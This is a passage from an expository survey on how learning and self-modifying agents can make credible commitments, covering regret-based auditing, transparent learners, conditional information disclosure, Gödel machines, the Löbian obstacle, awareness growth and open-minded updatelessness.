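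Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant can't tell whether it is in a test, or at least can't react to the fact. A program that learns is also harder to test, because the test shows only what the program does with its current memory. To find out what it will do in five years, the saver would have to feed it five years of data, and the data it actually receives may be different. The saver can repeat the test before each decision, but this doesn't help a partner who has to invest years in advance.

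A proof can cover data that nobody has seen. The regret bound for exponential weights, for example, holds for every possible sequence of payoffs. A partner can conclude from it that the program will do reasonably well for itself, but not that it will keep any particular promise. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. People can still write particular programs in a form that allows a proof, but a program found by training usually doesn't have this form.

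Outsiders can also examine a learning program's record afterwards. Hartline describes a proposal for regulators who worry that sellers' pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices above the competitive level. A regulator would estimate an algorithm's swap regret from its price and sales data and require that regret to be low, without restricting which algorithms sellers use. Regulators could thus hold a learner to a standard of behaviour, although a good record doesn't guarantee that it will meet the standard under new conditions.

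Partners who want to predict a learner may prefer one without swap regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which an opponent can find its best commitment fairly quickly by playing against such a learner. Against a mean-based learner, the number of rounds the opponent needs grows exponentially with the number of actions, because old data keeps influencing the learner's replies.

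### Learners that can see into each other

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) tested two learning programs that could predict each other. The programs played a game repeatedly and adjusted their parameters after each round. Each could see how the other made decisions and respond to it. Like Oesterheld's simulating program, each had to ignore the opponent with a small probability so that the chain of predictions would end. The learning methods, LOLA and SOS, also accounted for the opponent's learning.

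The programs reliably learned to cooperate with each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even in a single-shot game. They had much more difficulty in Chicken, where each tried to push the other towards the outcome that was better for itself, and sometimes both ended up with the worst one. Learning and seeing into each other's decisions were therefore not enough to prevent the clash that threatens agents in a commitment race.

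*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why most trained systems have difficulty reading each other in this way. A neural network may have billions of parameters, and a second network that took them all as input would have to be larger still. The first would then have to grow to read the second. The parameters also describe behaviour poorly, since rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of numbers but not what the network does.

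They instead had a language model, o4-mini, write each player's strategy as ordinary code. The model read the opponent's code, wrote a reply and tested it in the game. It then received error messages and a written account of the results, which an automatic procedure used to improve the model's instructions. The two players took turns doing this. In one test, each player earned 11 if they chose the best pair of matching actions, but lost 30 if one chose from the best pair and the other from the second-best. The players found the best pair almost immediately.

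Results were less stable in a second task, in which two agents moved around a grid and had to pick up food together. Some programs failed to run, and average performance fell in the later stages, so the procedure kept the best pair of programs it had found. In all these tasks the players wanted the same thing and had no reason to deceive each other. The experiments therefore show that a language model can adapt to published code, but they do not show whether rivals could rely on the result. The finished programs also do not read the opponent's code as they run. The language model does the adapting, so an agent that wanted to commit to this way of learning would have to bind itself to the model and its instructions, which are much harder to inspect than the programs.

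### What the program knows but others do not

A learning program may gather information that its owner wants to keep private and then reveal it through its behaviour. Hartline describes how to estimate what a bidder in repeated auctions is willing to pay, assuming only that the bidder has low regret. Suppose the bidder wins half of the auctions and pays 1 per auction on average, counting those it loses as 0. A higher bid would have won 70 per cent of them at an average payment of 2, so if the bidder has no regret, the item is worth at most 5 to it. A lower bid would have won 30 per cent at an average payment of 0.4, so the item is worth at least 3. The better the program learns, the narrower this range becomes.

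Sometimes an agent wants to reveal part of what it knows but can't do so safely. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over a territory. The first offers a division, and if the second refuses, they fight. The second country knows whether its army is strong or weak, but the first does not. The second could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack.

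Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak. A strong country gets 0.7 on average from fighting, so it won't accept less. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it offers only 0.1, and a strong country goes to war. An inspection would raise the offer to 0.7, but if the strong country then loses 0.3 to an attack on its weak point, it is left with 0.4, so it refuses the inspectors and fights.

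With conditional disclosure, the second country's program reveals the information only if the first country's program is bound to make an agreed offer and leave the weak point alone. If the agreed offer to a strong country is 0.75, the second country gets 0.05 more than it would by fighting, and the first gets 0.25 instead of 0.1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. In this model, players can reveal or withhold their information but can't lie about it.

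They also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program so that it discloses information as well as cooperating. It does both without checking with a small probability ε, and otherwise punishes programs that don't do the same. All the programs share a source of random numbers, so they stop simulating one another at the same point. A player that deviates can gain at most

```
u × ( 1 / (1 − ε)² − 1 )
```

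where u is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, this is about 2 per cent of u.

A program that has learned something usually stores it where anyone who reads the program can find it. An agent that shares its source code might therefore reveal its secrets before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the private data. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies inspect each other completely and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. The agents would still have to prove that the shared code really controls what they do.

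### Promising a property instead of a text

A learning algorithm changes its data but never its own rules, so it can't correct a flaw in how it learns. An agent could allow such corrections if it committed to a property of its program instead of the text. The mill, for example, needs to know only that the farm will plant grain, so the farm could let the program rewrite itself whenever it first proves that the new version will do so too:

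```
if there is a proof that program N keeps promise P,
and N is expected to do better than the current program:
    replace the current program with N
else:
    keep the current program
```

The program could then adopt forecasting methods that nobody had invented when the farm signed. It still couldn't rent out a diseased field for grazing, because the promise rules that out.

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a general design for a self-rewriting program. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and searches for proofs in the background. It also contains a formal description of its hardware, its code, its assumptions about its surroundings, and its goal. It may change any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change serves its goal better than continuing to search.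 An agent that wanted to make a promise could add keeping it as a further condition on every change.

The rule is strict because the machine can't make an improvement without first proving that it is one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that in any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, so the machine may have to pass up good changes. More often, a proof may exist but take too long to find. Most of what people know about large trained systems comes from testing them, which doesn't yield proofs of this kind.

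### Why a program has trouble trusting its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider a program that acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is acceptable. The program is meant to replace itself with a better one that follows the same rule and also uses T. The new program will face situations that the old one hasn't examined, so the old one can't check each future action individually. It has to show in general that the new program will act only if T proves the action acceptable, and that the action will therefore be acceptable.

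The second step of this argument assumes that whatever T proves is true, and the old program must prove this within T itself. Löb's theorem prevents it:

```
if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true",
then T proves P
```

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system T could prove for every statement P that P is true whenever T proves it, T would prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove this only for the statements it can already prove. Löb's theorem lets two proof-searching programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also keeps a program from giving general approval to a successor that reasons the same way.

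One workaround is for each program to use a weaker system than the one before. A stronger system can include the assumption that a weaker one is reliable, so the old program can approve a successor that relies on the weaker system. But a program that starts with ten such layers can make only ten such replacements, and each new version can prove less than the last. Benja Fallenstein developed a method that leaves the number of remaining steps unspecified, so every version can have the same design while vouching for its successor over one step fewer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered such techniques only a partial answer and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

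Methods that let a program place more trust in its successors carry the risk that a required task never gets done. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that has to press a button eventually but not immediately. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it may leave the job to the successor. If the successor and every later version reason the same way, the button is never pressed.

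An agent can avoid the problem for simple promises by keeping a small checker that no version may change. For the farm, the checker would let through only the instructions "wheat" and "barley". The rest of the program could then change without having to prove anything about its successors. A promise about consequences, such as never ruining the soil, is harder to check. The program could attach a proof to each instruction, and the checker could verify it mechanically in a fixed system, which is far easier than finding the proof. But a proof about the soil must start from assumptions about how soil behaves, and a checker that nobody can change will keep accepting those assumptions even after experience has refuted them.

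## Can an agent revise the assumptions behind its commitment?

An agent could bind itself to a program that revises its own assumptions. This is fairly easy when the program's author has thought of the alternatives. Awareness growth is the hardest case, because the agent discovers a possibility missing from the prior it used when it bound itself, and has to decide whether the commitment still stands.

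### Why conditioning can't add a possibility

Suppose a farmer gives dry and wet years a probability of 1/2 each. That leaves 0 for a year of soil disease, and conditioning can't raise a probability of zero. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson split conditioning into two requirements: the agent becomes certain of what it has learned, and its probabilities given that fact stay as they were. But a farmer who has never thought of soil disease has no earlier opinion about what else to expect if it comes. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence doesn't help either.

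Awareness can grow in two ways. In a refinement, the agent splits an old possibility into finer ones, as when the farmer realises that wet years can be windy or calm. In an expansion, the agent discovers a possibility missing from its list, as when the farmer learns that a year can be diseased, which is neither dry nor wet in the sense he had in mind.

The farmer could have reserved 5 per cent of his probability for "something I haven't thought of" and moved part of it to the disease once he knew about it, though the size of the reserve would have been a guess. Many philosophers consider such catch-all hypotheses defective and conclude that the standard theory needs amending. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the theory needs no amendment, because an agent whose awareness grows is always learning to draw finer distinctions.

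### Keeping the old odds

The best-known amendment is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires the agent to keep the odds between its old possibilities. If P is the prior before the discovery and P+ the prior after it, then for any two incompatible possibilities A and B that the agent already took seriously:

```
P(A) / P(B)  =  P+(A) / P+(B)
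```

If the farmer now gives the disease a probability of 1/5, he must give dry and wet years 2/5 each. The rule doesn't determine whether 1/5 is right. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that it leaves the new probabilities partly open, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the rule so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

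Steele and Stefánsson deny that rational agents must always keep the old odds, because a discovery can itself be evidence about those odds. Suppose the farmer thought dry and wet years equally likely only because he knew of no reason to favour either. He then hears that his region may have a climate cycle that brings runs of dry years. If he thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that next year belongs to such a run, and that otherwise dry and wet are equally likely, the probability of a dry year is now 3/5, and the odds have moved from 1:1 to 3:2. Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent whose awareness grows replaces its whole set of possibilities with a new one. This can change how the old possibilities relate to each other, so there is no general way to tell which probabilities the discovery leaves unchanged.

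They also proposed a restricted rule, which keeps the odds between two possibilities only if the discovery doesn't favour either of them. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, tests both rules on a pair of examples. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then the guest realises there may be a second tenant. Until then, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability. If all the old odds stay fixed, these two must remain equal, so the probability that the second tenant is singing must be zero. The restricted rule avoids this by keeping only the odds between Bob and the landlord, so the guest can give them 0.4 each and the second tenant 0.2.

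In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same as before, with heads in place of the landlord and the lion in place of Bob, so the restricted rule again allows probabilities of 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. But the coin is fair, so the probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the rest. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction gives the right answer in every case. What an agent should believe after a discovery depends partly on its dispositions towards possibilities it had never considered.

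Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by splitting the process into two stages. The agent first settles how its set of possibilities has changed and then assigns probabilities, so a rule like reverse Bayesianism can apply only at the second stage. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several priors and acts on the one it trusts most. A discovery can change which prior that is, so the agent's odds may jump even though it revises each prior by the rule. If such an agent has made a commitment, it might no longer trust the prior that led it to commit.

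### Asking what one should have chosen

Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its new probabilities and ask what it should do with them. In their version of Chicken, where the opponent moves first, Alice has resolved to dare whatever happens, because she expects every opponent to foresee this and swerve. She has never considered a stubborn opponent, one who dares whatever her policy is. This could be a car with no driver or, more likely in real bargaining, a party bound to a principle of fairness that Alice has never come across.

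The opponent dares. According to Alice's prior this was impossible, and it makes her think of stubborn drivers. (She might instead have wondered whether her eyes had deceived her.)

If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan. Macé and colleagues note that this isn't always possible, since an agent may discover a rule that forbids the very action it had planned. If she is open-minded, she goes through three steps:

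1. She asks what probability she should have given to stubborn drivers at the start, had she thought of them.
2. She works out which policy would have been best by that revised prior, among those consistent with what she has already done.
3. She follows that policy from then on.

Let p be the revised prior probability of a stubborn driver. Alice swerves if p is above 1/10, the same threshold as in the commitment race. If p is 1/20, she dares. By then she knows that the driver in front of her is stubborn, since an ordinary one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. A free agent would therefore swerve and lose 1, but the open-minded Alice crashes and loses 10 because she is still updateless about what she has observed. Open-mindedness changes her plan only if she would have chosen a different one at the start with the revised prior.

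Her decision thus depends on p, which reverse Bayesianism can't determine because her old prior contained only one type of driver, so there are no odds between the two types to preserve. For illustration, Macé and colleagues suppose that she treats both types as equally likely, so p is 1/2, though they call this unrealistic. She would do better to consider how evolution, for example, might have shaped the drivers she could meet.

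### An opponent who wants to be noticed

Suppose Alice would set p at 1/5. An ordinary driver who can predict this will dare, because he knows she will then swerve in case he is stubborn.

| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary driver | Against a stubborn driver | Average if p is 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some opponent's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policy the agent then adopts earns less against that opponent than its old policy would have. Alice is exploitable in this sense because she gets −1 against the ordinary driver when she could have got 0.

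They therefore define two versions of open-mindedness. In the ex-ante optimal version, an agent always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior. In the unexploitable version, it does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it accepted before the discovery. In this game the unexploitable Alice always dares, and by her revised prior she expects to lose 2 instead of 1.

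No agent can always satisfy both standards. Once the opponent has dared, Alice can't base her action on whether he is stubborn or only taking advantage of her, because her policy also determines what an ordinary driver does. She must dare to avoid exploitation, but she must swerve to do best by her revised prior. The conflict arises only if an opponent can cause the discovery and gains from the change of plan. A farmer can learn about soil disease without this risk because nobody spreads it to change what the farm grows.

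Alice could reduce the conflict by making a random threat. Suppose the ordinary driver has the same payoffs as she does and can predict the odds she uses but not the result. If she dares slightly more than one time in ten after seeing him dare, he expects to lose more than 1 by daring, so he swerves and she loses nothing. Against a stubborn driver, she loses 1.9 on average. With p at 1/5, her overall expected loss is 0.38. The random threat is better than always swerving when p is below about 53 per cent. Above that, she must again choose between being exploitable and expecting to lose more.

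### Why accept exploitation?

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because, if Alice endorses her revised prior, any other policy is worse by her own standards. They also think the unexploitable version gives too much weight to one kind of loss. Defenders of the proposal added in discussion that if Alice had known about stubborn drivers from the start, she would also have chosen to swerve, and ordinary drivers would have taken advantage of that too. The discovery therefore leaves her no worse off than if she had always known. Opponents also gain an incentive to tell her something only if she would have wanted to know it before choosing her policy.

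The proposal also weakens one motive for the commitment race. If an updateless agent judges its policy by the prior it would have had with greater awareness, it has less reason to stop thinking early.

A critic replied that Alice should have reserved some probability for surprises when she committed. The defenders agreed that this would make bad commitments less likely. But once she has thought of stubborn drivers in particular, she still has to choose between the prior she had and the one she should have had.

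According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would later prefer to close its mind and fix its policy only if at least one of three conditions holds: open-mindedness requires too much computation, the agent fears that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now, or others respond better to a closed-minded agent, for instance because they can simulate its policy more easily.

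The second circumstance could arise if opponents are good at telling frightening stories. Suppose Alice would set p at 1/20 after calm reflection, but expects a clever opponent to talk her into 1/5. She would then swerve and lose 1. By her calm estimate, always daring loses only 0.5 on average, so she does better if she closes her mind before the conversation. The third circumstance matters for any source-code commitment. To know what an open-minded farm will do, the mill must predict what the farm might discover and what probabilities it will then decide it should have started with, and reading the program may not be enough to predict this.

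### Does the race start again?

Kokotajlo, who described commitment races in 2019, doubted that open-mindedness would end them, because agents can influence one another's revised priors. If one agent commits to a strategy its rivals have never imagined, they may revise their priors to give it considerable probability. By those revised priors, the policy they should have chosen at the start may be to give in. Agents who foresee this have a reason to commit to outlandish strategies before their rivals do. Kokotajlo allowed that it may be harder to change what a rival thinks it should have believed at the start than to change what it believes now, but he expected this difficulty to solve only part of the problem.

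His other objection concerned logical evidence, which an agent gains by thinking, as in the pi game. Even an agent that ignores everything it observes has to reason its way to new hypotheses. For a digit of pi, it can say that even and odd were equally likely at the start. But if it learns of a conjecture and its proof on the same page, being open-minded requires it to ask how likely it should have thought the conjecture before it knew of either, and nobody has a good general method for answering this. The defenders conceded the point but said that it affects every theory that relies on such priors. Macé and colleagues had left logical uncertainty for later work. Kokotajlo thought that a solution that worked only for observations might still be progress.

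### The same coin every week

Abram Demski (2024) argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that agents which never revise their priors can't learn in the ordinary sense either. He changes counterfactual mugging so that the stranger returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the stranger would have paid $10,000 for each week the agent would have given up $100. Under the original prior, each payment has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given away $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it knew from the start hadn't happened.

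Some readers saw nothing wrong with this, and Demski admitted that the example would mostly persuade people who already agreed with him. He finds another example more convincing. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior includes strange worlds. In one of them, lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on the evidence like an ordinary agent. Suppose the agent gives this world a probability of 1 in 1,000 and expects a reward of $10 million there. Refusing the stranger is then worth $10,000 under the prior, more than the $4,945 or so the agent can expect from paying once. The agent therefore refuses, and it would keep refusing even after years on Earth without seeing any of these lizards.

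A commenter objected that any agent can have absurd beliefs, such as the belief that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that an ordinary agent can at least lower the probability it assigns to such beliefs as evidence comes in. An updateless agent always gives the lizards the same weight it did at the start.

Demski suggests a compromise called eventual learning, in which the agent is updateless about recent evidence but eventually acts on everything it has learned. For instance, it might always use the prior it would have had a year ago. It would then pay the returning stranger $5,200 over a year and stop. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $520,000. If the stranger tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, since each result would be recent. Demski doesn't claim that every rational agent must learn this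 way. An opponent who can wait a year could also outlast the agent's resolve, as the rival baker outlasted Alice's one-year threat.

Demski also considers treating the two outcomes of the toss as parties that bargain over how often to pay. Suppose the agent has $500, the stranger will come five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases:

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the coin favoured it | Wealth if it didn't | Product |
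|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice. Demski offers this as evidence that an agent can have some of the advantages of being updateless without sacrificing everything in one outcome.

Soto disagreed with this description. He argued that an agent that pays twice out of five times is updateless in two decisions and not in the other three, so it faces the same trade-off between learning and strategic advantage in each one. It also can't tell in advance which revisions of its prior are safe, because someone might punish it for exactly the revisions it allows. He thought open-minded updatelessness is a way of choosing sensible partial commitments within this trade-off but doesn't remove it. He would rather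 study which kinds of learning are safe in the real world. Demski accepted that any theory would need simplifying assumptions, but thought researchers could make them more realistic over time.

Another objection to Demski's defence was that an agent which revises its prior has a reason to rewrite itself to stop doing so. He answered that nobody had proved that even an updateless agent would keep its own way of deciding. The following year, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched basic results in *Understanding Trust* on when agents that maximise expected payoff, including several kinds of updateless agent, preserve such properties over time.

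### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory; Demski, 2025) turns the idea of bargaining into an explicit method. Its main example is an AI system whose designers don't know whether people value puppies or rainbows and think both equally likely. The system will find out soon after they switch it on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing.

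| The system's policy | Expected value if people care only about their own world | Expected value if they care equally about both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, an updateless system learns people's values and acts on them. In the last column, people who value rainbows want rainbows even in the world where everyone would have valued puppies, and vice versa. An updateless system then makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

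Demski's method starts from a fallback, which is what an agent that acts on its evidence would do. It then looks for a policy that improves on the fallback according to every hypothesis h, and maximises the product of the gains:

```
product over h of  [ value of the policy under h − value of the fallback under h ]
```

In the last column, any policy that does better than the fallback under one hypothesis does worse under the other, so the system keeps to the fallback and makes what people value. A commenter objected that if people really care about both worlds equally, making only rainbows is right, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the designers want to satisfy their true values, whichever they are, and not an average of their guesses.

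With this method, two exactly opposed hypotheses can block improvements that would help under every other hypothesis, because any gain under one of the pair is a loss under the other. If the set of hypotheses is very broad, each may have an opposite, in which case the agent never moves beyond the fallback.

In Chicken, the method would also take away Alice's threat. Her fallback is to swerve if the opponent dares, which gives her −1 against both ordinary and stubborn drivers. Any chance of daring makes her worse off if the driver is stubborn, and she gets nothing in return in that case. So she always swerves, even if she thinks only one driver in a million is stubborn. Demski had noticed the same difficulty with counterfactual mugging, where the agent gains nothing from the deal in the outcome where it pays. He imagined the payment might be part of a larger bargain in which each hypothesis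 gains something elsewhere, but he hadn't worked out what the other hypotheses would offer.
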